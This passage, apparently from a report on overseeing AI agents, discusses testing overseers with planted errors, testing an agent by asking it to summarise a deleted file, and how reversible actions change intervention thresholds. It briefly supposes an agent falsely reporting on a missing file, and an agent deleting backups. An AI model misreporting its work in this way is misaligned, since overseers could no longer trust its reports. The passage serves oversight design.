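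Deployers can test both the overseer and the agent. To test the overseer, they can plant known errors in the agent's work, as the municipality could among its candidates' scores, and arrange a break or more training if the overseer misses them. To test the agent, they can ask it to summarise a file that they have deleted and check whether it reports that the file is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests tracking how long people take over each review, but acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, an overseer could leave the review window open while doing something else.

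Making actions reversible reduces how much the overseer has to know beforehand. In the earlier example, the threshold for intervening was 10% because an error caused a loss of 100 and an intervention caused a loss of 10. If someone can always undo the error, and doing so limits the total loss to 20, the overseer needs to intervene beforehand only when the chance of an error is above 50%. But people can undo only the errors they notice. If they notice 80% in time, the average loss from an error is 36 and the threshold falls to about 28%.

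A deployer can easily restore code if it keeps old versions, and files if it keeps backups that the agent cannot delete, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. It could hold such messages for an hour before sending them, but an overseer who sees only the agent's summary may have no reason to stop one.
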